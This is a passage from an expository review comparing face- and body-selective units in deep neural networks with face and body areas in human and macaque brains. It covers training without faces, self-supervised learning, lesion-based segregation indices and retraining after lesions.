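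Baek and colleagues suggest that random wiring could give a newborn animal a rough preference for faces, which experience then refines. Lu and Wang (2025), in *Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks*, reject the analogy between an untrained network and an infant's brain, which already has structured connections at birth. The objection seems fair, because a random network can show that a preference might arise without learning or a genetic plan for faces, but it can't show that this is how the preference arises in infants.

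### Training on object labels

Most of the trained networks in this research learned from ImageNet, whose standard training set has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, none of them for faces. But Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* that many of the pictures show people incidentally, such as an angler holding the fish named in the label. When the team obscured the faces, the accuracy of networks trained on the pictures fell by no more than 1 per cent.

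Recognising faces therefore contributes very little to a network's score on this task, and face-selective units appear anyway. Prince and colleagues found units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and characters in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet labels. With a different collection of labelled photographs, Ecoset, van Dyck and Dobs found that up to about 12 per cent of the units in a layer were face-selective and far fewer were body-selective. (Labels that name individual people have a further effect, and the dual-task network, which has such labels, develops filters on which its face task depends.)

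Training on labelled images doesn't always strengthen the face preferences found in untrained networks. Baek and colleagues trained AlexNet on three versions of ImageNet: 500 categories chosen to contain no recognisable faces, the ordinary 1,000 categories, and the ordinary 1,000 plus a category of faces. Average selectivity fell below the untrained level with the first two versions and rose above it only when the face category was added. The added faces came from the study's own picture set, so some of that rise may reflect training on pictures like those in the test. The number of face-selective units fell in all three cases, from a pooled total of 4,267 before training to 2,452 without faces, 3,561 with ordinary ImageNet and 3,585 with the face category. The researchers think training sharpens the strongly selective units and eliminates the weakly selective ones.

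This seems to conflict with the finding of Prince and colleagues that training more than doubled the share of selective units, but the two teams looked at different layers. Baek and colleagues stopped at the last convolutional layer, whereas Prince and colleagues found the doubling in fc6, and selectivity in their trained network became more common and stronger with depth. The teams also used different categories, tests and training objectives. Any of these differences could matter, and a count from one layer is poor evidence about a whole network.

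### Training without labels

Self-supervised training removes the labels that would otherwise indicate that some pictures belong together. Prince and colleagues mainly used a version called Barlow Twins, which Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021) introduced. It starts by making two distorted copies of every picture in a batch. Each copy is a random crop, resized, and may also be mirrored, blurred, turned greyscale or altered in colour. The same network processes both copies and produces a long list of numbers for each.

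The training objective depends on how these outputs correlate across the batch. Let Cᵢⱼ be the correlation between output i for the first copies and output j for the second copies. The network's weights change so as to reduce

L = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ²

The first sum is zero when each output correlates perfectly with itself across the two copies, meaning that cropping or recolouring a picture doesn't change the network's description of it. On its own, this sum would allow all the outputs to carry the same information. The second sum discourages that because it is zero only when different outputs are uncorrelated. The constant λ sets the balance between the two sums, and Zbontar and colleagues got their best results with 0.005. The balance is less uneven than it may seem, because their network had 8,192 outputs and so about 67 million pairs of different outputs.

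Both sums are necessary. Zbontar and colleagues measured how well a simple classifier could sort ImageNet pictures using what the network had learned. Accuracy was 71.4 per cent with the full objective, 57.3 per cent with only the first sum, and 0.1 per cent (chance) with only the second.

The formula doesn't refer to categories, but when Prince and colleagues trained AlexNet this way on ImageNet, it developed separate groups of units for faces, bodies, scenes and characters. The mean t-values across the network were 9.3 for faces, 8.9 for scenes, 8.1 for characters and 7.4 for bodies, and the units kept their preferences on the separate colour pictures. Removing each group harms the recognition of different things, as a later section describes. A second self-supervised method, which trains the network to represent five altered versions of a picture similarly to each other and differently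 from recently processed pictures, also produced all four groups, though with fewer body-selective units.

Prince and colleagues attribute the result to the variety of the training pictures. To give over a million photographs distinct descriptions, a network needs features that capture how they differ. Pictures that look alike, such as those of faces, get similar descriptions, and some units come to respond mainly to pictures with those descriptions. If so, the selective units should depend on what the training pictures contain, and Prince and colleagues suggest that body-selective units are scarce because ImageNet has too little variety of posture and social interaction. They did not test this by changing the pictures.

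The experiment shows that a network doesn't need category labels to develop selective units, but the result may not hold for every set of images. People assembled ImageNet by searching for named categories and choosing pictures that showed them, so human categories shaped the collection even though the network received no labels.

### Training without faces

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network Selectively Deprived*, tested whether face-selective units appear only if the training pictures contain faces. They ran a face detector over ImageNet, then had two people check the remaining pictures and removed any that either thought showed the face of a human, another primate, a cartoon or a humanlike object. They also dropped categories left with fewer than 640 pictures. They then trained a new AlexNet with object labels on the remaining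 662,619 pictures in 736 categories.

The researchers counted whole filters, averaging each filter's output over all positions, and compared faces with 204 object categories. In the network trained without faces, two filters in the last convolutional layer were face-selective, compared with four in an ordinary AlexNet. Their preference for faces was also much weaker. On average, they responded 1.29 times as strongly to faces as to the next-highest object category, compared with 3.63 times in the ordinary network. Five more networks trained without faces each had one or two such filters, so the result did not depend on one random start.

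Xu and colleagues then replaced the last layers of each network with a new classifier and trained it on faces, to test whether features learned without faces could support two of the abilities that are easy to confuse. They did the same with ResNet-18, a deeper network.

| Accuracy, per cent | AlexNet, no faces | AlexNet, ordinary | ResNet-18, no faces | ResNet-18, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
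| Telling faces from objects | 86.5 | 93.9 | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Identifying 133 people | 69.3 | 65.9 | 65.3 | 59.8 |

Removing faces from training made the networks somewhat worse at telling faces from objects and slightly better at identifying people. Xu and colleagues offer a plausible reason. In the ordinary AlexNet, responses to faces were similar to one another and different from responses to objects. In the network trained without faces, responses to faces varied more and overlapped more with responses to objects, which makes faces harder to tell from objects but easier to tell from one another. The new classifier learned from 250 photographs of each person, so the results do not show that a system can identify people without ever having encountered faces.

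Another weakness of the comparison is that the ordinary networks had trained on nearly twice as many pictures and 264 more categories. The two kinds of network had similar overall accuracy on objects, so this probably doesn't account for the large difference in selectivity, but a control network trained on an equally small collection that included faces would have shown whether it does.

The face-selective filters in the network trained without faces responded about equally to upright and inverted faces, while those in the ordinary AlexNet responded more strongly to upright ones. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, report the opposite for five networks trained on objects, which classified inverted faces 5 to 8 percentage points less accurately than upright ones. But they had first retrained the last layer of each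 network on thousands of face photographs, which could have produced the effect. They also describe the ImageNet pictures as free of human faces, which is doubtful given how many Xu and colleagues had to remove.

*A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* describes a similar experiment in macaques, which were reared from birth by keepers whose masks hid their faces but not their hands or bodies. After a year, brain scans showed no face regions, although regions for hands, bodies and scenes had developed in their usual places. When the monkeys later saw faces, their face regions never became as strong as those of normally reared animals. Both experiments indicate that a strong preference for faces depends on exposure to them. The experiments are less comparable for bodies. The masks hid only faces, whereas deleting every picture that contains a face also deletes most pictures of people, so the networks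 of Xu and colleagues must also have trained on far fewer bodies.

### Adding language

Lu and Wang tested the effect of training a network on descriptions of its pictures as well as their labels. They took ResNet-50, a 50-layer network already trained on ImageNet labels, and used another model to write a caption for every picture. A language model converted each caption into 768 numbers that represent its meaning. They then trained the network further to produce both these numbers and the correct label. Its accuracy on the labels stayed at 76.1 per cent.

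In a late layer, the share of face-selective units rose from 2.01 to 7.01 per cent and that of body-selective units from 1.27 to 5.34 per cent. Units selective for places and written words also became more common, but each group became less selective, as measured by an index with the same formula as the FSI.

These two changes are compatible because the count came from t-tests, and a small preference can pass a t-test if it is consistent. The tests were also lenient, with each comparison using 72 pictures per category and the usual 5 per cent significance level, uncorrected for the number of units, although the researchers checked the selected units on new pictures. The localizer included faces, bodies, places, words and scrambled pictures but no ordinary objects, so some "face-selective" units may respond just as strongly to a dog or a teapot.

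Captions may have this effect because they mention people whom ImageNet's labels leave out. The label for the angler's photograph names only the fish, but a caption would probably mention the man holding it. If so, any source of information about people, including ordinary labels, could have produced the extra units. Lu and Wang attribute the change to language itself, which they think spreads information about a category over more units. They don't describe a control network given the same amount of further training without captions, so the additional training may also have contributed.

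They found the same pattern in CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their accompanying text. CLIP had more selective units than the plain ResNet-50, but they were less selective. The pattern is therefore less likely to be peculiar to one round of further training. However, CLIP also learned from a different and much larger collection of pictures, which could have changed its units regardless of the text.

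## Body-selective units and units that respond to both faces and bodies

Photographs of people usually show a face and a body together, so a network can learn a single pattern that covers both. A unit that responds to a photograph of someone standing might be responding to the face, the legs or the outline of the whole figure. The same problem arises with brain scans, and it makes body-selective units and regions harder to identify than face-selective ones.

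*Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses* (2025) gives some idea of how closely faces and bodies are associated in natural photographs. It describes an encoding model, a fitted formula that predicts a brain area's response to an image from the activity of a network's units. For one participant's EBA, 61 per cent of the 2,000 pixels weighted most heavily in the model's predictions lay on bodies and 36 per cent on faces. For another's, the figures were 72 and 25 per cent. The EBA itself may not respond to those faces, since the model may draw on them because a face is a good clue that a body is nearby.

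### Choosing pictures of bodies

If the body pictures in a localizer include heads, a unit that detects faces will respond to them too. Researchers can crop out the heads, as fLoc does for its whole bodies, blur the faces, or show separate hands and legs. Each of these choices affects the results. Some body parts evoke stronger responses than others, and one experiment found that the EBA responded to hands and feet but not to fingers. *Individual variation in the functional lateralization of human ventral temporal cortex* points out that faces and bodies may also look more separate in the brain when the body pictures differ from faces mainly in having visible limbs.

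Face-selective regions and cells can also respond when the face isn't clearly visible. *Integration of head and body orientations in the macaque superior temporal sulcus* describes experiments in which a blurred head on top of a body activated face-selective regions in monkeys and people. Face-selective cells in monkeys also responded to an object that covered the face, as long as it was on top of a body.

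Whether a region or unit counts as body-selective depends as much on the comparison pictures as on the pictures of bodies. *From localization to distribution*, a review from Maastricht University, covers 233 articles on the extrastriate body area (EBA), 189 of which located the area with their own materials. About half of the 189 used still pictures of bodies, 19 per cent used body parts, and the rest used anything from basketball moves to words describing actions. The most common comparison was between bodies and chairs, which cannot show whether a region prefers bodies to faces. The same problem arises in networks. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), a comparison of body parts with objects picked out a cluster of units that responded about as strongly to faces as to bodies.

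The Maastricht team then measured how much the choice of comparison changes the result. They analysed scans of 18 people who had watched one-second videos of faces, moving objects, bodies with blurred faces, and scrambled versions of all three. They compared bodies with scrambled bodies alone, and then with scrambled bodies, faces and objects together.

| Body-selective region, group analysis | Against scrambled bodies only (mm³) | Against scrambled bodies, faces and objects (mm³) |
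|---|---|---|
| Right EBA | 51,936 | 18,688 |
| Left EBA | 34,456 | 2,488 |
| Right fusiform gyrus | 10,728 | none |
| Left fusiform gyrus | 4,096 | none |

When the comparison included faces and objects, the left EBA shrank to about a fourteenth of its size and both fusiform patches disappeared. We would expect this if much of the tissue responds to faces or objects as well as bodies, but a stricter test can also miss real but weak preferences. This stricter comparison was still more lenient than the tests Prince and colleagues ran on network units, because it pooled the other categories instead of comparing bodies with each one separately.

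The stricter comparison found a right EBA in 14 of the 18 people and a left one in 11, and its size varied between two runs with the same person. But in all but one of the people with a right EBA, the area included the same groove in the cortex, the anterior occipital sulcus. The 768 published locations the team collected look much less consistent, and those in the right hemisphere spanned more than six centimetres from front to back. Some of this spread comes from researchers who used the name EBA for activity in roughly the right place without running a localizer. The EBA therefore seems to have a fairly stable location, but its borders depend on the test.

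The team also argues that the EBA does more than represent bodies visually, because studies have linked it to planning actions, perceiving emotion and feeling that one's body is one's own. But many of those studies contradict one another, and some may have measured neighbouring tissue. For example, a region involved in carrying out actions overlapped with the EBA by only 19 per cent when researchers located both in the same people.

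### Face, body and mixed units in one network

van Dyck and Dobs (2025), in *Deep Neural Networks Provide Insights into Distinct and Shared Selectivity*, examined how far a network trained on everyday objects separates faces from bodies. They sorted the units of their Ecoset-trained AlexNet with pairwise t-tests on the fLoc pictures. A mixed-selective unit preferred both faces and bodies to everything else but did not separate the two.

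Body-selective and mixed-selective units each made up at most about 2 per cent of a layer, compared with about 12 per cent for face-selective units. So units that prefer bodies to faces were no more common than units that respond to both.

These percentages depend on the number of pictures, because a unit counts as mixed when a test finds no significant difference between its responses to faces and bodies. The invented unit from the section on localizers averaged 3 for faces, 2 for bodies and 1 for objects. With 288 pictures per category, its t-value for faces against bodies was 3.4, which made it face-selective. With 80 pictures per category, that value falls to 1.8, which is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The unit still responds significantly more to bodies than to objects, with a t-value of 2.5, so it now counts as mixed. A larger localizer would probably reclassify some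 mixed units as face- or body-selective.

The continuum that van Dyck and Dobs found when they tested the units on new pictures may also be partly due to the small number of pictures. They used only 100 each of faces, bodies and objects, which makes each unit's score less certain.

*The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* compared the responses of whole layers of AlexNet to 240 pictures from six categories, so its evidence doesn't depend on sorting units into types. At every stage, responses to faces resembled responses to other faces more than responses to bodies, but responses to faces and bodies were most similar to each other in the deep layers.

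### What the units encode

A unit that prefers bodies does not necessarily carry detailed information about them. To test whether such units do, van Dyck and Dobs trained linear classifiers on the outputs of each type of unit, using the same number of units per type in each layer. One task was to identify 100 people from their faces, as in Lado and Dobs's experiment. The other was to tell apart six body parts, such as arms and legs, with 12 to 16 pictures of each.

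In the middle and late layers, face-selective and mixed-selective units were better than the others at identifying people. In the middle layers, body-selective and mixed-selective units were better at telling body parts apart. Units with no preference did worse than the relevant selective units on both tasks, which suggests that information about identity isn't spread evenly through a layer. The experiment described earlier lacked such a comparison.

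However, telling an arm from a leg requires sorting images into categories, while identifying a face requires distinguishing individuals within one category. The study did not test whether body-selective units can distinguish one person's body from another's. Silencing the units tests more directly whether the network uses this information. As a later section describes, removing body-selective units impairs some kinds of recognition more than others.

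### Comparing the units with face and body areas

van Dyck and Dobs also compared the units with brain activity from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection of fMRI scans from eight people who each looked at thousands of photographs. They used the roughly 5,000 photographs per participant that contained people. Their encoding model predicted the response of each voxel, the smallest block of tissue that a scan measures, as a weighted sum of the outputs of units in fc6. No weight could be negative, so units could only add to the prediction. The fitting procedure also penalised the sum of the weights, which reduced most of them to zero and left a small set of units for each voxel.

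Face-selective and mixed-selective units often respond to the same photographs, so both will predict a face area to some extent. A semi-partial correlation isolates what each type adds. For two types it is

r_unique = (r_F − r_M × r_FM) / √(1 − r_FM²)

where r_F is the correlation between the voxel's response and the prediction from face-selective units, r_M is the same for mixed-selective units, and r_FM is the correlation between the two predictions. If these were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, the unique correlation for face-selective units would be 0.33. Squaring it gives the share of variance they alone explain, about 11 per cent, compared with 25 per cent if they received credit for everything they predict. With three types, the calculation removes whatever the other two predict together.

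Face-selective units made the largest unique contribution in face areas, and body-selective units in body areas. Mixed-selective units contributed about equally to both. The units also accounted for unique variance in the voxels where the FFA overlaps with the fusiform body area.

### Separate pathways, partial integration or one system

These results are relevant to a dispute about how the brain recognises people. One hypothesis is that it processes faces and bodies in separate pathways. Another is that the pathways are distinct but their information is combined at some stage. A third is that a single system processes both, with faces and bodies at the two ends of a range.

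Mixed-selective units count against complete separation, especially as they help predict responses in both face- and body-selective brain areas. They also appear in early layers and become more prominent in later ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that faces and bodies are processed separately until the final stages. Partial integration fits the classifier results well, since face- and body-selective units carried more information about their own category while mixed-selective units carried information about both. But a single system could produce the same results if the units at the two ends of its range were specialised, and the single-system hypothesis also predicts the continuum. Van Dyck and Dobs therefore conclude that the evidence supports either progressive integration or a single system, without deciding between them.

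AlexNet has a single chain of layers, with no separate routes built in for faces and bodies. It can therefore show whether learning alone separates the two, but not whether the brain's wiring does. The brain data are more relevant, but each voxel was 1.8 millimetres across and contained a very large number of neurons. A voxel containing both face cells and body cells would resemble a mixed-selective unit even if no single cell preferred both.

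Kliger and Yovel (2024) similarly argue that because face and body areas are neighbours, the brain can represent a whole person among other objects without cells dedicated to whole people. In *Mesoscale functional organization of face and body areas in the macaque brain*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) used voxels about a twenty-sixth of the volume and found that face and body areas in monkeys have smaller subdivisions.

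Recordings from single cells provide better evidence of integration. *Integration of head and body orientations in the macaque superior temporal sulcus* reports that cells in the front of the monkey's inferior temporal cortex respond more strongly to a face in its natural place on a body than to the same parts in an unnatural arrangement. In *Evidence for integrated visual face and body representations*, Harry, Umla-Runge and colleagues also report signs of integration towards the front of the human temporal lobe. Partial integration seems the best supported of the three hypotheses for the brain, because it accounts for these findings and for the separate effects of magnetic stimulation on face and body judgements.

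### Several features within one body area

Placing units on a range from faces to bodies still assumes that one number captures what they respond to. van Dyck, Hebart and Dobs (2026), in *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex*, found much more variety than this in the brain. They used the four participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset who had completed every session and seen about 10,000 photographs each. Their method, non-negative matrix factorization, approximates the response of voxel v to image i as

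x(i, v) ≈ w(i, 1) × h(1, v) + … + w(i, D) × h(D, v)

Each of the D terms is a dimension, a pattern of response that many voxels can share. w(i, d) is how strongly image i activates dimension d, and h(d, v) is how much that dimension contributes to voxel v. Neither can be negative, so dimensions cannot cancel each other out. The method uses no category labels. The researchers ran it 100 times for each area and person, kept the dimensions that recurred, and matched them across the four people. To interpret the dimensions, they showed 38 volunteers the images that activated each one most strongly and asked what those images had in common.

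The FFA had 8 dimensions that were consistent across all four people, and the EBA had 20. The most consistent one in the EBA was for whole bodies. Others were for arms, hands, faces, movement, sports, food, vehicles, indoor scenes and text. The dimensions formed distinct clusters within the area but also extended far beyond it. Those found in the EBA helped predict responses in face areas, and FFA dimensions helped predict responses in body areas.

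Weakly selective voxels at the edges of the EBA could have produced this variety. To check, van Dyck and colleagues measured how concentrated each voxel's weights were, with an index

s = (√n − Σ|xᵢ| / √Σxᵢ²) / (√n − 1)

where xᵢ is the voxel's weight on dimension i and n is the number of dimensions. The index is 1 if a voxel has weight on a single dimension and 0 if it has equal weight on all of them. With 20 dimensions, a voxel with equal weight on five would score 0.64. If the most body-selective voxels responded only to bodies, they should have had the highest scores. In the EBA, however, the correlation between selectivity and concentration was −0.03. In the FFA it was 0.23, which was not quite significant, so a weak relationship there remains possible.

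People in the photographs often hold food and stand beside vehicles, so a dimension labelled "food" may partly reflect hands or postures. Yashiro, Sawayama and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the content of semantic representations in body-selective regions*, address this kind of problem by analysing which objects occur together in descriptions of scenes. A voxel that responds to several dimensions could also contain many cells that each respond to only one.

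Recordings from individual cells suggest that a narrowly tuned cell need not be a body detector, though. Kalfas, Kumar and Vogels (2017), in *Shape Selectivity of Middle Superior Temporal Sulcus Body Patch Neurons*, recorded from 77 cells in two monkeys, in a body-selective region located by scans that compared headless monkey bodies with objects. For each cell, the researchers began with silhouettes, altered the ones that produced the strongest responses, and repeated this for at least five rounds. People later judged only 40 per cent of the cells' best shapes to be animal-like, so many cells in a region that prefers bodies on average responded most strongly to a shape that didn't look like a body.

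The units in a network may be even further from representing bodies as such. In *Feature-based principles of category selectivity in human visual cortex*, van Dyck and Dobs (2026) found that a few mostly semantic properties accounted for which categories evoke selective responses in the human brain. Networks required more properties, most of them visual. A unit that passes every test for body selectivity could therefore be responding to a feature such as a long, branching shape, which is more common in pictures of bodies than in the other pictures in the localizer.

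Body-selective units therefore probably form a varied group, in which some respond to limbs, others to particular postures, and others to shapes that bodies share with other things. A network is unlikely to have a single "body unit" whose output indicates whether a body is present. Silencing the unit with the highest body score might remove the response to outstretched arms but barely change the response to a seated figure.

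## Removing the filters a task depends on

A localizer picks out units by what they respond to. Researchers can instead switch filters off and rank them by how much worse the network then performs. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues took this approach in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (Science Advances, 2022). They asked why the brain has separate regions for faces, and whether a network that learns both to identify people and to classify objects comes to use different filters for each task.

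### Using features learned for the other task

A separate face system would be unnecessary if the features that distinguish a chair from a table also distinguished one person from another. To test this, the team trained two VGG-16 networks, one only to identify faces and the other only to classify objects. They then showed both networks photographs of 100 unfamiliar people and trained a simple classifier to identify each person using the outputs of each network's penultimate layer. The classifier was right 82.2 per cent of the time with the face-trained network and 29.3 per cent with the object-trained one, compared with 1 per cent for guessing. The object-trained network gave better results for unfamiliar objects.

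In *Why Are Face and Object Processing Segregated in the Human Brain?*, Dobs, Kell and colleagues (2019) ran an earlier, easier version of the test with only ten people and found a smaller gap. The classifier scored 100 per cent with the face-trained network and 65 per cent with the object-trained one. For ten kinds of object, the scores were 50 and 88 per cent. Features learned from objects may capture coarse differences between people, such as hair or age, which are enough to separate ten people but not a hundred.

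These figures seem to conflict with those of Xu and colleagues, whose networks identified people fairly well after training without faces, but their classifier was trained on 250 photographs of each person, while the one in the 2019 test had nine. More examples let a classifier use weaker clues. Training on objects therefore seems to leave information about identity in a network's outputs, but in a form that a classifier can't easily use with only a few pictures of each person.

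### One network for both tasks

Although each network did poorly on the other's task, a single network can do both with little loss of accuracy. In 2019, Dobs and colleagues built networks that shared their early layers between the tasks and then split into two branches at one of seven depths. Even a network that shared everything up to its last layer scored 93.99 per cent on faces and 55.37 per cent on objects, compared with 94.60 and 57.22 per cent for separate networks.

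Either a common pool of features serves both face and object recognition well, or the shared network divided its filters between the two tasks without being explicitly trained to do so. Lesions can distinguish these explanations, but accuracy can't, because good scores are consistent with both. If the tasks use a common pool, removing the filters that matter most for faces should harm object recognition about as much.

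The dual-task network that the team lesioned in 2022 had learned to recognise 1,714 people and 423 categories of object. It chose its answer from a single list of 2,137 labels, with nothing to mark which were people and which were objects. Dobs called this "basically just one big task" (Michalowski 2022, *An optimized solution for face recognition*). The network again did nearly as well as networks trained separately on each task.

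Because the network's possible answers include both people and objects, it also has to learn to tell faces from other things. After a lesion, it could mistake a face for another person's or for an object, such as a bicycle. Only the first error is purely a failure of face identification, but a single accuracy figure combines the two unless the test restricts the network's answers to people's names.

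Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, used the same pictures to train networks that separate these abilities. One network learned object categories with a single label, "face", for all faces, and another learned individual people with a single label for all objects. They then tested the networks for pareidolia, the tendency to see faces in ordinary objects. Of the five networks they compared, only the dual-task network used face-like features such as eyes when it classified these objects as faces. Learning to identify individuals can therefore change how a network decides that something is a face. Lesioning the network with the single "face" label would show whether learning to tell faces from objects is enough for a network to develop filters dedicated to faces.

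### Ranking filters by the damage

Dobs, Martinez and colleagues ranked the filters in each convolutional layer by how much removing them raised the network's loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Loss is more sensitive than accuracy. If removing a filter lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.6, the network still gives the right answer, but its loss for that picture rises from 0.11 to 0.51.

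The team used a greedy ranking, which takes the most damaging filter first, then the next, without going back to compare whole sets. Testing every possible set would have identified the most damaging one, but the last convolutional layer has 512 filters, and there are more than 10¹⁰⁹ ways to choose 20 per cent of them.

A greedy ranking can miss filters that duplicate each other. If two filters detect the same pattern, removing either one does little harm because the other still works, so both may rank low even though removing both would do serious harm. Removing the most damaging set of a given size could therefore do more harm than removing the same number of top-ranked filters.

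The team ranked the filters separately for faces and for objects. Neither ranking is based on which pictures activate a filter most. A filter could respond more to cars than to faces and still rank high for faces, if later layers use its output to tell people apart.

### The segregation index

Ranking filters by their effect on faces more or less guarantees that removing the top ones will harm face identification. The informative result is what happens to objects. To measure this, the team calculated the drop in accuracy on each task as a proportion of the original accuracy:

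d = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

Let d_own be the drop on the task whose filters the researchers removed, and d_other the drop on the other task. The score for that lesion is

s = (d_own − d_other) / (d_own + d_other)

and the segregation index is the average of s over the two lesions, one of face filters and one of object filters. The formula has the same form as the face selectivity index, with losses of accuracy in place of responses. A score of 0 means that both tasks suffered equally, and 1 means that only the intended task suffered.

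The accuracies in this example are invented.

| Filters removed | Face accuracy, per cent | Object accuracy, per cent | Drop on faces | Drop on objects | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 60 | | | |
| Top face filters | 45 | 45 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Top object filters | 81 | 24 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Removing the face filters lowers accuracy by 45 points on faces and 15 on objects. The drop on faces is three times as large in points but only twice as large proportionally, because accuracy on objects was lower to begin with. A proportional drop twice as large always gives a score of 1/3, because (2x − x)/(2x + x) = x/3x. The segregation index, 0.52, is the average of the two scores.

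Since x cancels out, the index measures how one-sided the damage is, not how severe. A lesion that lowers accuracy by 2 per cent on one task and 1 per cent on the other also scores 1/3. Readers need the accuracies to tell a mild impairment from a collapse.

### Segregation across the layers

Dobs, Martinez and colleagues removed the top 20 per cent of filters for each task, one layer at a time. The index was low in the early layers and rose with depth to a maximum of 0.75. If the two lesions were equally one-sided, an index of 0.75 means that each harmed its own task seven times as much as the other task.

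Unless a lesion improves the other task, s can't exceed 1, so an average of 0.75 means that both lesions scored at least 0.5. Each lesion therefore did at least three times as much harm to its own task as to the other, so the average can't come from one selective lesion and one that harmed both tasks equally. This is a double dissociation between lesions of the same size, so task difficulty can't explain it.

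Miao and Dobs (2025), in *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, later used the same network and reported accuracies for its last convolutional layer. Removing the top face filters cut face accuracy from 92.54 to 30.45 per cent, a relative loss of 67 per cent. Removing the top object filters cut object accuracy from 52.34 to 21.19 per cent, a relative loss of 60 per cent. (They state the drop in face accuracy as 59.8 points, but the two accuracies are 62.09 points apart.)

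Both impairments are severe but incomplete. Guessing among 1,714 people would be right about 0.06 per cent of the time, so a score of 30.45 per cent is still more than 500 times better than chance. The other four-fifths of the layer must carry a good deal of information about identity.

A control experiment tested whether the ranking procedure could produce segregation between any two tasks. It used two tasks that each contained a random mixture of faces and objects, and the segregation index was 0.01. So the procedure doesn't create segregation by itself, and the network doesn't use separate filters for arbitrary groups of labels.

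Much simpler networks behave similarly. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) found that the parts of a small artificial network specialised only when the features of its environment were meaningfully separable, and more readily when the network's resources were limited. Building a network out of distinct modules did not guarantee that they would do different jobs. This fits the low index for mixed tasks, since a random half of the people and objects has no features of its own.

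### Explaining the segregation

According to Medical Xpress' *The spontaneous emergence of brain-like functional specialization in neural networks* (2022), the team's experiments indicated that the segregation came from visual features of middle and higher complexity that differed between the tasks, rather than from biases in the image collections. Such biases were possible because the photographs of people and objects came from different collections, which might have differed in framing or background. The team also generated images that made particular filters respond strongly. The images for face filters and object filters were more specific to their tasks in later layers. Early filters detect simple patterns that both tasks need, which would explain why the index starts low.

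To test whether faces are unusual, the team trained two more networks, one on food and objects and the other on cars and objects. Both networks separated their two categories to some degree, but cars separated from objects later in the network than faces or food did, and less completely.

The result for cars complicates the comparison with the brain, which has no known region for them. If training on two tasks were enough to produce a specialised region, people who can recognise many models of car should have some brain tissue dedicated to cars. One response is that most people don't learn to distinguish cars as finely or as often as faces. Another view, the expertise hypothesis, holds that the face system is a general system for fine distinctions, which car experts also use for cars. Kanwisher, Gupta and Dobs (2023), in *CNNs reveal the computational implausibility of the expertise hypothesis*,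 found that networks trained on ordinary objects provided a better starting point for expert discrimination than networks trained on faces, so a system that reused its face features to learn about cars would start at a disadvantage.

Dobs, Martinez and colleagues also asked 14 people how similar various faces looked and 15 people how similar various objects looked, then checked whether each network represented the same pairs as similar. The dual-task network matched people's judgements on both faces and objects, which makes it a more plausible model of human vision than a network trained on either task alone. However, the comparison used whole layers, so it doesn't show that the segregated filters were responsible for the match.

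Nancy Kanwisher, one of the team, told Michalowski that the brain has a separate face system "because that is what an optimized solution looks like". The experiments support only the weaker claim that training with no bias towards faces can produce a segregated solution, so an innate plan for a face system isn't necessary to explain one. They don't show that segregation is better than the alternatives. Testing that would require comparing the segregated network with one that had the same training but was penalised for using different filters for the two tasks. If the penalised network did just as well, segregation would merely be a solution that training tends to reach.

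### Tasks that no set of filters separates

A high segregation index is good evidence that two tasks rely on different filters, but a low one is harder to interpret because tasks can be separate in a network without using different units. Suppose the face task needs a quantity f, the object task needs a quantity o, and one unit outputs f + o while another outputs f − o. Silencing either unit ruins both tasks, because the remaining output isn't enough to recover f or o. But f is half the sum of the two outputs, and o is half their difference. A researcher who knew this could subtract f from both outputs, leaving o and −o, without harming the object task.

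Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for hidden separation of this kind. They trained recurrent networks, which process inputs one step at a time, on 11 simple cognitive tasks. They then tried to impair one task without another, using a score for double dissociation that also counts collateral damage. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other was to report which of two stimuli was stronger.

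| What the researchers removed | Networks with softplus units | Networks with tanh units |
|---|---|---|
| Individual units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions found by rotating the units' outputs | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions found by a more flexible linear transformation | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Softplus is a smooth version of the rule that replaces negative totals with zero, while tanh gives outputs between −1 and 1. In the tanh networks, lesions of individual units suggested that the two tasks were inseparable, but removing combinations of outputs separated them fairly well. VGG-16 replaces negative totals with zero, so it may be a favourable case for lesioning whole filters. The same test could fail in a different type of network that separates faces and objects just as well.

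Saha and colleagues report a similar pattern in vision networks for the content of a picture and its artistic style. When they assigned each unit of a transformer to either content or style, the two groups hardly differed in what they represented. A flexible transformation of the same outputs separated content from style clearly. They measured this by checking which pictures the network represented as similar, not by testing what it could no longer recognise, so the result is weaker evidence than a lesion experiment.

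### Retraining after the lesion

Starting from the lesions described above, Miao and Dobs tested whether a network that had lost its face filters could learn to identify people again. They retrained the dual-task network with its original pictures and training procedure. In some runs they switched the filters off only at the start, so that training could bring them back. In others they kept the filters off throughout.

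After retraining, face accuracy returned to its original level or higher even when the face filters stayed off. The network also recovered fully when Miao and Dobs permanently removed both the face and object filters, which together made up as much as 40 per cent of the layer. A task got worse only if they left it out of the retraining.

The first lesion impaired face identification because the later layers had learned to rely on the face filters, but with more training the network could get the same information from other filters. A lesion without retraining therefore can't show whether filters are necessary for the task itself or only for the network as trained, and a claim that certain filters are "necessary for face recognition" could mean either. The difference also matters to anyone who deliberately removes a person from a model, since further training may undo the edit.

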